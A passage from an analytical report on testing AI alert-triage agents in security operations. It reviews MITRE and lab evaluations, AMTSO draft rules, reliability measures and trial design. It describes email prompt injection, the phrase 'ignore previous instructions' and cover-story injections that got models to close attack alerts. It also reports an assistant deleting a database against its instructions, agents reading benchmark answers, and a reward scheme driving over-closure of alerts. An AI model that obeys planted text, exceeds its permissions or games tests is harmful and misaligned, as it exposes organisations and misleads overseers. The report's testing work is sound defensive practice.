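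It is also easier to confirm that something is a threat than that it is safe. AWS points out that a working exploit proves a vulnerability is real, but no similar test proves that code is safe. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* notes that most tests of attacking agents therefore score only the result. An evaluator can likewise score a triage agent's catches of staged attacks by outcome alone, but needs to read the trace to judge its dismissals, especially since the agents in ALERT-BENCH dismissed so many attacks after searches that found nothing. Learned classifiers leave no such trace, so an evaluator must rely almost entirely on outcomes on well-chosen cases.

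Saxe also supports measuring outcomes. The slides describe the most mature stage of development as continuous testing on freshly labelled data from real use, and the later abstract calls for moving evaluation from the laboratory into production. For a buyer, that evidence comes late, and a wrongly dismissed attack may never show up in it. Reading traces can reveal a recurring flaw in the reasoning before it causes a missed attack.

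Reading only the traces behind wrong verdicts would miss agents like Agent B, so an evaluator should also read a random sample of the traces behind correct verdicts. If a fifth of the correct verdicts rest on bad reasons, 14 traces are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

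## What do independent tests and testing standards cover today?

Few buyers have time to check every label, rerun every attack and read all the traces, so many of them rely on outside tests. Independent laboratories have tested security products for decades, but they developed most of their methods before anyone sold language-model agents.

### MITRE's imitation attackers

The best-known test comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and has run the ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE copies the behaviour of real attackers and records what each product detects.

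Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how the tests are prepared. Analysts choose a group of attackers and reconstruct its methods from published reports, malware samples and alerts. Developers then write tools that imitate the group's and build a network for a fictional victim. Finally, detection engineers examine the evidence the attack leaves and determine what a product should detect.

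MITRE carries out the attack one step at a time. For each step it records whether the product reported anything and how much the report explained. The two highest categories require an alert that describes what the attacker is trying to do and how. MITRE publishes these counts but doesn't rank the products.

In the round published in December 2025, MITRE (2025) imitated two groups. Scattered Spider is a criminal group that tricks employees into giving away their logins and then moves into the company's cloud accounts. Mustang Panda spies for the Chinese state. Eleven vendors took part, and the attacks had 90 steps in total.

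*Game of clones* (2025), by Sophos, one of the 11, describes the attacks in detail. In the Scattered Spider attack, an email that seemed to come from the IT department sent an employee to a fake login page. The page captured the employee's login session, which the attacker used to enter the company's Amazon cloud account, create a new administrator and copy files to storage outside the company.

The Mustang Panda attack closely followed published accounts of the real group. Its malware passed through the same sequence of Windows programs as malware that the security company Trend Micro had described earlier that year. This makes the test realistic but may favour a product whose language model was trained on those accounts.

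Sophos also noticed that the test differed from real conditions in some ways. The test company's "office" computers ran in the same Amazon organisation as its cloud servers. In the Mustang Panda attack, the intruder went straight from the first computer to the server that controls all the company's accounts, without first having to steal a more privileged password. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade press, adds that MITRE's network has none of the old systems and accumulated exceptions that cause most of the trouble in real companies.

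### What "100% detection" counts

After MITRE's 2025 round, Sophos advertised "100% detection" of all 90 steps, with a footnote saying that the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. MITRE lets vendors change their products during the test, for example by adding detection rules, and then runs the attack again. It marks the results that depend on such a change. A vendor that makes these changes is tuning on the test cases. Preparation begins even earlier, because MITRE names the attackers months in advance. Brook Chelmo, who works in marketing at the security vendor Exabeam, uses the term "MITRE Mode" for a version of a product with settings that nobody would use in daily work.

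IT-Administrator recounted the 2025 results, including only detections that fell in the two highest categories and needed no configuration change. Three of the 11 products still scored 89 or 90 out of 90 steps, with no false alarms. The median product scored 33, and the weakest scored 10. A buyer who sees "100%" should therefore ask whether the score holds under these rules.

The round's 90 steps are closer to a sample of two or three attacks than to one of 90, because the steps of one attack tend to be caught or missed together, like variants of one technique. If the steps were independent, a perfect score would support a claim of at least 97% recall. One product reported 23 of the 28 Mustang Panda steps in the two highest categories but none of the 62 Scattered Spider steps. The medians were 19 of 28 for Mustang Panda and 21 of 62 for Scattered Spider. A company that keeps most of its data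 in the cloud should look at the Scattered Spider result and ignore the total.

A vendor can also count detections by stage instead of by step. Sophos groups the same 90 steps into 16 stages. If one detected step were enough to count a stage as detected, a product could score 100% by detecting 16 steps, one in each stage.

A perfect detection count isn't always desirable. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, written about the 2024 round, gives the example of opening a Unix shell to type commands. ATT&CK lists this as an attacker's method, but system administrators do it routinely. Forrester suspects vendors who claim 100% of showing only the flattering part of their results, or of using settings that are unrealistic outside the test. Sophos noted that in the 2025 round, too, the intruder typed several commands that legitimate administrators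 ran elsewhere in the scenario. The intruder's commands looked suspicious only in context, for instance because the user had logged in from an address outside the company.

### False alarms in MITRE's rounds

Until 2023 MITRE measured only detection, so a product could improve its result by raising an alarm at everything. In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to the attacks and began counting false alarms and the total number of alerts. One participant that year produced more than a million alerts over three scenarios. In 2025, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* (2025), CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Some products combine related alerts into one case, so a low count doesn't mean that a product detected less.

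IT-Administrator counted 40 false alarms in MITRE's 2025 round. Three products had none, but one that ranked in the top third for detection had 12. These figures help a buyer compare products, but they can't replace a false-positive rate. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender called the harmless activities planted in the test "booby traps" and pointed out that they cover only part of what could set off a false alarm. Because MITRE chooses these activities, there is no meaningful number of harmless cases to divide by to get the false-positive rate that the base-rate formula needs.

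MITRE also tests whether products block attacks. Forrester describes seven such tests in 2025, one of which contained only harmless activity. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of that activity. MITRE dropped another test, in which an intruder changed the settings of the service that logs employees in to other systems, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. This is an example of the oracle problem, since even the specialists who wrote the attack could not produce a reliable list of correct answers for it.

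The published format doesn't measure variation between runs. The vendor can change the product before the second detection run, so a different result may be due to the change or to random variation. This hardly matters for a product built from fixed rules, but if the product includes an agent, a buyer can't tell whether a step detected only in the second run would be detected in a third.

### Three vendors withdraw

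Thirty vendors took part in MITRE's evaluations in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would sit out that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). All three said, in similar terms, that they needed their engineers for product development. SentinelOne (2025) still praised the evaluations and described itself as a strong supporter of MITRE.

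Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the test takes vendors a lot of time. He conceded that MITRE makes each round harder than the last and may have gone too far in 2025. He also acknowledged that a forum in which vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, pointed to the counting of alerts and the unfamiliar cloud attacks. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily for publicity rather than better security. CrowdStrike competes with all three companies and had skipped the 2024 round. Nobody has shown whether the three companies expected to do badly.

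The withdrawals leave gaps that buyers can't fill with older results. CrowdStrike was missing in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025, so neither round allows a comparison between them. Microsoft's 2024 result can't replace a 2025 one because MITRE changes the attackers and the measures every year. Clancy himself says the rounds don't form a series.

MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 to strengthen the programme, and Clancy planned to revive the vendor forum. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round without adjusting its product to the scenarios. As of mid-September, the 2025 results were the latest.

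### Other laboratories

Palo Alto Networks has left MITRE's test but still takes part in other independent testing. It passed both of this year's large tests of business products by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, and has joined a new British one.

In its detection test, AV-Comparatives (2026) ran a single attack in 14 stages. It switched off the products' blocking functions, because a product that stops an attack at the second stage can't be tested on the other 12. For each stage, it recorded whether the product raised an alert or only kept data that an analyst could find later. It also ran separate scenarios of harmless administrative work. AV-Comparatives certified nine products and doesn't name the others, so a buyer can't tell whether an unlisted product failed or never entered.

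AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports a broader test of prevention and response, with 14 products and 50 attacks that each ran from a fraudulent email to data theft. Eleven products reached the required combined score of 92%. Fifty complete attacks are much better evidence than 90 steps of two attacks. But if the combined score were a simple catch rate, 46 of 50 would give a Wilson interval of 81% to 97%, so a product just above the required score might be no better than one just below it. One laboratory prepared all 50 attacks, so they may resemble one another more than attacks by 50 different intruders would.

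SE Labs, a London laboratory, announced its PIVOT programme in September 2026. According to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026), its testers imitate known attackers from beginning to end and record separately whether a product only identifies an attack, interrupts it before serious harm, or raises an alarm while the intruder carries on. A single detection rate would merge these three results. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. SE Labs expects to publish in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

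### Rules for testing products that guard AI agents

Laboratories and vendors also write common rules through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO's *Documents* lists guidelines for testing "agentic security products", which its members adopted on 2 September 2026. Employees of both laboratories and vendors wrote the draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which members circulated for review in June and could still reword before the vote.

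The AMTSO guidelines apply to products that protect AI agents. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant that reads and answers email. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. A product covered by the guidelines might remove the instruction or block the outgoing message.

The June draft treats a test case as valid only if the attack succeeds when the product is absent or switched off. Otherwise the product gets credit for preventing harm that would never have happened. Suppose a tester tries 100 such emails, and the assistant obeys 30 of them without the product and five with it. The vendor could advertise that 95% of the attacks failed, but 70% would have failed without the product. The product stopped 25 of the 30 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 83%.

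Checking once that the attacks work without the product isn't enough, because the model's response can vary and its provider may update it during the test. AMTSO therefore recommends running the attacks without the product both before and after the test. The same reasoning suggests running each attack several times with and without the product. If an attack succeeds in six of ten runs without the product and one of ten with it, those results give a fairer picture of the product than any single pair of runs.

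For the same reason, AMTSO separates what the product does from what the model does. Its draft has six outcomes, which would look like this for the email assistant:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevented | The product blocks the outgoing message |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alarm, but the list goes out |
| Model refusal | The assistant declines to follow the instruction, and the product does nothing |
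| Model recognition | The assistant remarks that the email looks suspicious, but the list goes out |
| Missed | The list goes out without any warning |
| Inconclusive | The tester can't establish what happened |

Testers report a refusal by the model but don't credit it to the product. This matters if a customer keeps the product but switches models, because the new model may not refuse the same requests.

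A tester records "inconclusive" when logs are missing or contradictory, when the test network breaks down, or when the system's randomness makes the result impossible to determine. This is more honest than forcing every run into a pass or a fail, but it lets testers inflate a score by leaving out the inconclusive cases. If a product prevents 80 of 100 attacks and misses five, with 15 inconclusive, its true prevention rate is between 80% and 95%. A tester who drops the 15 would report 94%. AMTSO wants reports to define "inconclusive" but sets no rule for how to score it, so a reader should look for the number of inconclusive cases first.

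When a model's randomness affects the result, AMTSO recommends repeating the test and reporting the distribution of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. Testers choose the number of runs, but should justify it and give error margins. They should also state which model and version the agent used, its sampling settings, and what they reset between runs, including the agent's memory. Readers can therefore check the report for many of the causes of verdict flips.

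False alarms get a separate score. The tester has to include legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an authorised export of a whole database to an approved address. But the draft contains no estimate of how often attacks occur among ordinary requests, and without one a customer can't work out what share of the product's alarms will be real.

AMTSO didn't write these rules for agents that triage alerts. A triage agent investigates alerts itself, and the draft excludes ordinary tests of endpoint, network and malware protection unless they are part of a claim to protect agents. An evaluator could still borrow several of its ideas. In some tasks of SIABench, the test built from analysts' training exercises, the provider's policy filters stopped GPT-5. A stopped investigation is neither a dismissal nor an escalation, so it needs its own category.

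Laboratories began testing such products before the guidelines were in place. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a test of AI security gateways, which filter traffic between users and a model. SecureIQLab started the test in April 2026, and AMTSO gives the test's publication date as 20 July, six weeks before it adopted the guidelines.

### Analysts with an agent, and benchmarks for models

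The study that comes closest to testing a commercial triage agent appeared in October 2025. Dropzone AI, which makes the agent, commissioned it from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In the study, 148 security professionals investigated two alerts, some with the agent and some without. Those with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

The comparison measures whether the product helps the people who use it, which laboratories mostly ignore. However, it covers only two alerts. Adding analysts makes the average for those two alerts more precise, much as rerunning an attack does, but it doesn't show whether the product helps with other alerts. Two alerts are also too few to show how often analysts would follow the agent when it is wrong, which is the main danger of giving them one.

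Other benchmarks test the language model rather than a product. Meta and CrowdStrike published CyberSOCEval in 2025, with multiple-choice questions about malware and about written reports on attackers. The best models of that year got well under half of the malware questions right, which rely on records from CrowdStrike's sandbox. A high score would not show how well a model handles records from customers' computers, where Kaya and colleagues' detectors lost most of their recall, or how well it finds evidence it has not been given. ALERT-BENCH and Chona and colleagues' threat-hunting test require the agent to search for evidence. SOC-bench, which researchers proposed in 2026, would go further by setting five connected tasks within one large ransomware attack, but the proposal contains only a design and no product results.

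General guidance on testing AI is more statistically advanced than the security industry's own guidance. In early 2026 NIST published a draft on how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks of language models, and a second document on the statistics. The second distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A buyer should likewise separate a product's recall on 20 staged attacks from its recall on future ones. The US Defense Department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems treats testing as work that continues after a system enters service, which is the right response to drift. Neither NIST nor the Defense Department wrote for buyers of security products, so a buyer would have to work out how the advice applies to attacks and alerts.

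### The programmes against the problems

The table leaves out PIVOT, which has no results yet.

| Programme | Variation between runs | Small samples | Base rates | Shift | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2025 round | Second run only after possible changes | 90 steps, but two groups of attackers | Counts false alarms and alerts, gives no rate | New attackers each year, one artificial network | Rewards alerts that explain a step |
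| AV-Comparatives, 2026 | None in the announced results | One attack in May, 50 in September | Harmless administrative work in the May test | Laboratory attacks modelled on real ones | Separates alerts from stored data |
| AMTSO draft | Repeated runs, reported as a distribution | Error margins, but no minimum number of cases | Separate false-alarm score, no expected share of attacks | Names the model and version, states limits | Scores outcomes, with logs as evidence |
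| Cloud Security Alliance study | Many analysts on each alert | Two alerts | Not measured | Two prepared alerts | Scores the analysts' conclusions |
| CyberSOCEval | Not its subject | Hundreds of questions | Not measured | Sandbox records | Scores chosen answers |
| NIST and Defense Department guidance | Statistical methods from NIST | Statistical methods from NIST | Nothing specific to rare attacks | Testing continues in service | Nothing specific to alert investigations |

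## What should a trial measure, and how should it be run?

Outside tests can help a buyer choose which products to try, but they don't use the buyer's own alerts. The buyer has to run the tests that do, and part of that work is still ordinary software testing.

### What ordinary tests still settle

A triage agent is a language model with a good deal of conventional software around it, which fetches logs, signs in to other systems, stops runs that take too long, records each step and carries out the verdict. This software should behave the same way every time, so a failed test points to a fault that an engineer can find and fix.

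The evaluator should check the agent's connections to its data sources before scoring it, because a missing connection can look like poor judgement. In Canale's simulated company, one detection pipeline raised 64% more false alarms when it lacked the device inventory, the table that links each laptop to its owner. To check the connections, the evaluator can plant a marked event in every log source and see whether the agent can retrieve it.

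To check permissions, the evaluator signs in with the agent's own account and tries things the agent must never do, such as deleting logs or disabling an administrator. The system that receives each request should refuse it. Instructing the model not to do these things is no substitute for that refusal. UnderDefense (2026), a security company that deploys such agents, contrasts limits built into the system with "hopeful prompt text". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

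The evaluator should test time limits at the busiest hour. In Canale's simulations, daily peaks overloaded the detectors long before the average load did. Systems that queued the excess events fell hours behind, and systems that dropped them missed attacks in proportion to the number dropped. The evaluator should also cut a connection halfway through an investigation and check that the unfinished alert goes to an analyst instead of closing. The log of that run should include every tool call, every reply and the model's version.

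Ordinary tests are most valuable for confirming fixed rules. Suppose ordinary code sends every alert about the payroll server to an analyst, whatever the agent concludes. The evaluator can try a few alerts on each side of the rule's boundary, and the results will hold in later runs because the model doesn't affect them. The test doesn't show whether payroll is the right server to protect.

A rule gives much less protection if it relies on something the model writes. Canale's rule let a model close an alert only if the model stated at least 90% confidence. Two small models that Canale had trained for triage stated exactly 90% on every alert, so this part of the rule never stopped them. One of them closed every alert for 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. An ordinary test would have passed the rule, because the rule would have blocked a made-up answer with 89% confidence.

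### Twelve measures of reliability

One correct run proves little about the agent's judgement. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making assess reliability, and used those methods to define twelve measures for AI agents. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
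| | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each kind of action are in two runs |
| | Order of actions | How few edits would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail at random, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and new date formats, divided by normal accuracy |
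| | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
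| | Harm | One minus the average severity of violations, in the tasks that had any |

An agent that handles an alert correctly in all five runs, or in none, has an outcome consistency of 1 on that alert. With four correct runs, consistency is 0.36, and with three it is 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the average would hide a rare disaster.

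The researchers tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and reading files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers made a fifth of the tool calls fail, changed data formats or paraphrased the instructions. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

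Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the lowest-ranked agent at 17% accuracy and 0.69 reliability, and the highest-ranked at 75% and 0.87. The researchers call the reliability gains small, but that judgment depends partly on the scale. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the error rate falls by a factor of 3.3 and the gap to perfect reliability by a factor of 2.4.

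Outcome consistency has little relation to accuracy on the open-ended questions in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*. An agent that answered 20% of them correctly scored 0.72 for consistency, and one that answered 75% correctly scored 0.64. Buyers should therefore consider a consistency score only together with recall. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

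Newer models have become better calibrated, but on the GAIA benchmark they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong. An agent that states 70% confidence on every alert and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence won't help an analyst choose which verdicts to check. Many vendors promise that their agent will pass uncertain cases to a person. The evaluator can test this by counting how many of the missed attacks the agent had marked as uncertain.

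The agents coped well with failing tools, but paraphrasing the instructions made some models considerably less accurate. The researchers did not test security tasks or deliberate attacks, so their measures are more likely to apply to a security trial than their scores are.

A model that is always right is also always consistent, so better models could eventually make these measures unnecessary. For unattended work with high stakes, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, that this would first take an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Amazon's triage agent, which caught 97.1% of the attacks in SIR-Bench, is well short of that.

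### Eight steps

A trial of an agent's judgement can follow this order:

1. Write down the claim to test and the cost of each kind of error.
2. Record the versions of the product and its model.
3. Collect recent cases from the company's own network, and keep some of them from the vendor.
4. Run every case several times.
5. Change details that shouldn't affect the verdict.
6. Run the product beside the analysts, without the power to act.
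7. Read a sample of traces, starting with dismissals.
8. Repeat the tests after every model change.

A useful claim is specific enough to be proved false, such as "The agent escalates at least 90% of attacks that set off an alert on our office network, and passes on at most 20 harmless alerts a day." "The agent is accurate" is too vague to test. Le advises researchers to state which population a result covers and when it would not hold. The example claim covers the office network but not the company's cloud accounts.

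A claim about recall should state the limit on false alarms, because recall means little without it. In Canale's simulation, simple signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 a day, they found 1%. A pipeline that combined weak signals about the same person or machine, and gave less weight to rules that fired often, found 49% with a limit of ten a day.

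An agent should be allowed to close an alert only when the expected cost of missing an attack is lower than the cost of having an analyst read the alert. If an analyst's time on one alert costs $10 and a missed attack costs the company $400,000 on average, closing an alert unread saves money only if the chance that it is an attack is below 10/400,000, or one in 40,000. A rule that lets an agent close alerts at 90% confidence, taken literally, allows up to a one-in-ten chance that a closed alert is an attack.

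Vendors may have built in a very different balance without the buyer knowing. Canale trained a small model with a points system. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and sending it for review earned nothing, while closing an attack lost 1 point and sending it for review earned half a point. If the chance of an attack is p, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. In all six training runs, the model came to close more alerts from kinds of attack it had not seen in training. Canale suspects the points system caused this but could not test that.

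The record of versions should include the settings, the vendor's instructions to the model, the connected log sources and the contents of the agent's memory. AMTSO asks laboratories for much the same information in its draft.

*AI for Security*, a 2023 guide from the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) project, recommends building test cases by collecting and labelling the latest samples from the network where the product will run. The harmless cases should include activity that looks like an attack, such as nightly backups and software rollouts.

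The cases kept from the vendor should include whole kinds of attack, not just extra examples of the kinds the vendor has tuned on. Canale's complete pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the kinds its rules had been tuned on and 14 of 81 (17%) of the kinds Canale had held back, a gap that more examples of the familiar kinds would not have shown.

The evaluator also has to remove the answers from everything the agent can read. Rabanser's team found that some of its agents had access to a folder containing the correct GAIA answers. A file path revealed the name of the test, and some agents went directly to websites that host the answers.

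### Repeating and varying the cases

Five runs per case are enough to expose most unstable verdicts. The evaluator should restore the agent's memory before each run and spread the runs over different times of day, since a busy server can change the output. A single repeat can be misleading. When Canale repeated one triage run at temperature zero, the verdicts on all 169 alerts were identical, but by the rule of three, up to about 2% of such verdicts could still change. Canale also notes elsewhere that Gemini 4 with reasoning does not always give the same output at that setting.

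The next step is to change details that have nothing to do with the attack, such as the computer's name, the date format, the order of the fields or the number of unrelated log lines, and check that the verdict stays the same. *MARS* (2026), a study of malware analysis with three language models, added a large amount of unrelated material to the evidence. Recall didn't change measurably, but the share of harmless files that the models labelled benign fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. An evaluator who varied only the attacks would have missed this, so the harmless cases should be varied too.

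CyBOK suggests two rougher variations. The evaluator can feed the product garbage to see how it handles truly unfamiliar input, and can alter attacks it catches easily, for instance by slowing them down.

Text that an attacker controls needs separate tests. Canale added fixed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" to the logs, and they almost never worked. Cover stories worked much better, such as a program that claimed to be a debugger authorised for an urgent repair. Canale also tested an automated attacker that saw only the verdict, using attacks that the model had escalated when there was no cover story. Within eight attempts, it got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a cheap model, to close 56% of them. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. A vendor's demonstration that its agent ignores planted instructions is therefore weak evidence that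 the agent resists cover stories.

### Beside the analysts

The product then runs in shadow mode, giving verdicts on live alerts without being able to close them, while analysts do their normal work. The analysts decide on each alert before they see the product's verdict, so it can't influence them. UnderDefense includes shadow mode in a rollout of 12 to 16 weeks, and a guide on Microsoft's community site calls going straight to autonomous agents "a recipe for expensive failure". Both pieces of advice come from companies that sell security products or services, but the buyer loses no protection during the test because its old process continues.

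A month in shadow mode gives a good estimate of false alarms but a very poor one of recall. A company with 200 alerts a day and 20 real attacks a year would collect about 6,000 harmless alerts and one or two attacks. The evaluator should therefore stage attacks during the month without telling the analysts. This also measures how many attacks the analysts miss, and the agent should miss fewer.

According to Forrester, having in-house experts review every answer is the only method that guarantees accuracy at scale, provided the experts are right. Shadow mode applies this method for a month. When the agent and the analyst disagree, a senior colleague should examine the alert without knowing who gave which verdict.

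The evaluator should count the attacks the agent misses as well as the alerts it wrongly closes. In one of Canale's tests, flash-lite closed 31 of 59 alerts that showed an attack, which left 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. In another, Gemini 4 closed 109 such alerts, but each attack still had another alert open. A vendor's figure for "alerts correctly closed" can't show this difference.

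Reading traces takes the most expert time, so the evaluator should start with every staged attack that the agent dismissed, then read the alerts that it dismissed and an analyst escalated, and then a random sample of the other dismissals. If all 59 dismissals in that sample rest on sound evidence, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the other dismissals are unsound. The security team at Box, a file-storage company, reports in *Big Security Bet #1* that its model sometimes gave high-confidence verdicts on limited or ambiguous evidence. The team responded by making the model follow its steps in a set order and requiring observable evidence before any conclusion. An evaluator can check traces for both the order of the steps and the evidence behind each conclusion.

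After the purchase, the vendor should have to announce every model change, and the buyer should then rerun the trial's cases along with some new ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest automating such tests and stating the pass mark as a share of successful runs, such as at least 95%. CyBOK also recommends testing a frozen copy, but buyers can rarely get one when the agent runs on the vendor's servers.

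### A worked decision

Suppose a company stages 100 attacks, each of which sets off one alert, and runs a triage agent five times on each alert. The agent escalates 88 of the alerts in all five runs and four in none. Of the other eight, it escalates four in two runs and four in three, so it catches these eight attacks in half of their 40 runs.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall (460 catches in 500 runs) | 92% | 87% to 97% |
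| Attacks caught in all five runs | 88% | 80% to 93% |
| Attacks caught in at least one run | 96% | 90% to 98% |

If the agent will run once on each alert, the average is the right figure. If attackers can easily repeat an attack until it works, the 88% is more relevant. The 96% is the most that rerunning the agent could achieve. The 88% would probably fall with more runs, so a buyer can compare vendors on this measure only if each vendor's agent was run the same number of times.

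The company also gives the agent 2,000 harmless alerts from its own network. The agent escalates an average of 200 of them (10%) per run, and 260 (13%) in at least one of three runs.

The company has 73,000 alerts a year, about 20 of them from real attacks. An alert costs $10 to read, the agent costs $150,000 a year, and each extra run costs 11 cents, the price that Tsegai and colleagues measured for their agent AIDA. The company is considering four ways of working:

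- The analysts read every alert, and there is no agent.
- The agent runs once on each alert and closes whatever it dismisses.
- The agent runs three times and closes an alert only if all three runs dismiss it. The eight unstable attacks have about an even chance in each run, so one of them slips through on average, along with the four that the agent never catches. Recall is 95%.
- A fixed rule sends all alerts from the most important machines to the analysts, and the agent runs three times on the rest. The company estimates that the rule covers a fifth of its alerts and half of its attacks.

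Assume for now that the analysts recognise every attack they see.

| | Alerts read per year | Cost of reading and agent | Attacks missed per year | Total if a miss costs $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 73,000 | $730,000 | 0 | $730,000 |
| Agent, one run | 7,300 | $223,000 | 1.6 | $863,000 |
| Agent, three runs | 9,490 | $261,000 | 1.0 | $661,000 |
| Fixed rule and three runs | 22,192 | $385,000 | 0.5 | $585,000 |

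The company should choose the fixed rule with three runs. An agent that closes nine in ten alerts and has 92% recall would be worse than no agent if it ran once and acted alone.

The best option depends heavily on the cost of a missed attack. If that cost is below about $63,000, a single run is cheapest. Between about $63,000 and $248,000, it is best to run the agent three times, and between about $248,000 and $690,000, to add the fixed rule. Above that, the analysts should read everything. A company that doesn't know the exact cost may still know which range it falls in.

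The assumption that analysts catch every attack they see has little effect on the comparison. If they overlooked 5% of those attacks, the expected cost would rise by $400,000 without an agent and by $390,000 with the rule and three runs. The increases are similar because nearly all attacks reach an analyst in both cases.

The recall figure matters more. The fixed rule with three runs beats reading everything only if recall over three runs is above about 91%. The trial caught 95 attacks out of 100, which gives a 95% interval of 89% to 98%, so this choice is probably but not certainly right. Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger worry. One of Canale's small models wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from ten kinds of attack it had not been trained on. If a quarter of next year's attacks were new to the agent and it missed 36% of them, the expected cost would rise to about $895,000. That is a good reason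 to spend the next week of testing on new kinds of attack, even if it means testing fewer variants of the old ones.

The same results provide a baseline for later tests. Two runs of the unchanged agent give different verdicts on about four of the 100 attacks, because each of the eight unstable ones has a 48% chance of a different verdict. If a run after a model update differs from an earlier run on five attacks, that is probably chance, but a difference on 15 means the update has changed the agent's judgement, even if its total score is the same.

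### With fewer attacks, less time and less money

Many buyers have no collection of labelled attacks and only a few weeks to decide. Five runs on all 2,100 cases in the example would cost about $1,200 in computing, at 11 cents per case per run, but people's time costs much more. If staging an attack takes two hours, 100 attacks take 200 hours, or $12,000 at the analysts' rate of $60 an hour. That is still small compared with the $278,000-a-year difference between the agent acting alone and the best option.

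A company that can't spare the 200 hours could do a smaller version in about three weeks:

- It stages 30 attacks, taken from its own past incidents and from free attack tools, and runs the agent three times on each.
- It takes 300 harmless alerts from closed tickets and has a second analyst recheck a sample of the labels.
- It runs the agent in shadow mode for two weeks.
- It reads the traces of all dismissed attacks and of 20 other dismissals.
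- It keeps a fixed rule that sends alerts about its most important machines to a person.

The smaller trial estimates the workload quite well. If the agent escalates 30 of the 300 harmless alerts, the true escalation rate for harmless alerts is probably between 7% and 14%, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 alerts a year in the example. The trial can also expose a bad product, a broken connection or an agent that tends to dismiss alerts when its searches find nothing.

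But 30 catches out of 30 support a claim of only about 90% recall, and 29 out of 30 support about 85%. The company couldn't tell two good vendors apart, and it would learn almost nothing about rare kinds of attack or about decline over time. Three runs would also miss many verdicts that change from run to run. Even if all 20 dismissals checked are sound, that result is consistent with up to 14% of dismissals being unsound.

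With so little evidence, the buyer should give the agent less power. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does by itself, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to an analyst who checks its work, but not as a replacement for the analyst. In the example, the company could let the agent gather evidence for every alert and close none. The company would save less of the $730,000, but it could stage a few new attacks each month and, as results accumulate, let the agent start closing alerts one kind at a time.

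### What to ask for instead

| Usual measure | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Attacks caught in one run | Average recall, share caught in every run and share caught at least once, with intervals and the number of runs |
| Accuracy or F1 | Recall within the number of false alarms that the analysts can read |
| Precision in the trial | Expected real and false alarms per day at the company's own volume |
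| Share of alerts closed | Attacks left with no open alert, beside the number of harmless alerts closed |
| Score on the vendor's or a public test set | Separate scores on recent local cases and on kinds of attack that the vendor has not seen |
| Score that stays the same when the test is repeated | Share of cases whose verdict changes between runs |
| Stated confidence | Share of missed attacks that the agent had marked as uncertain |
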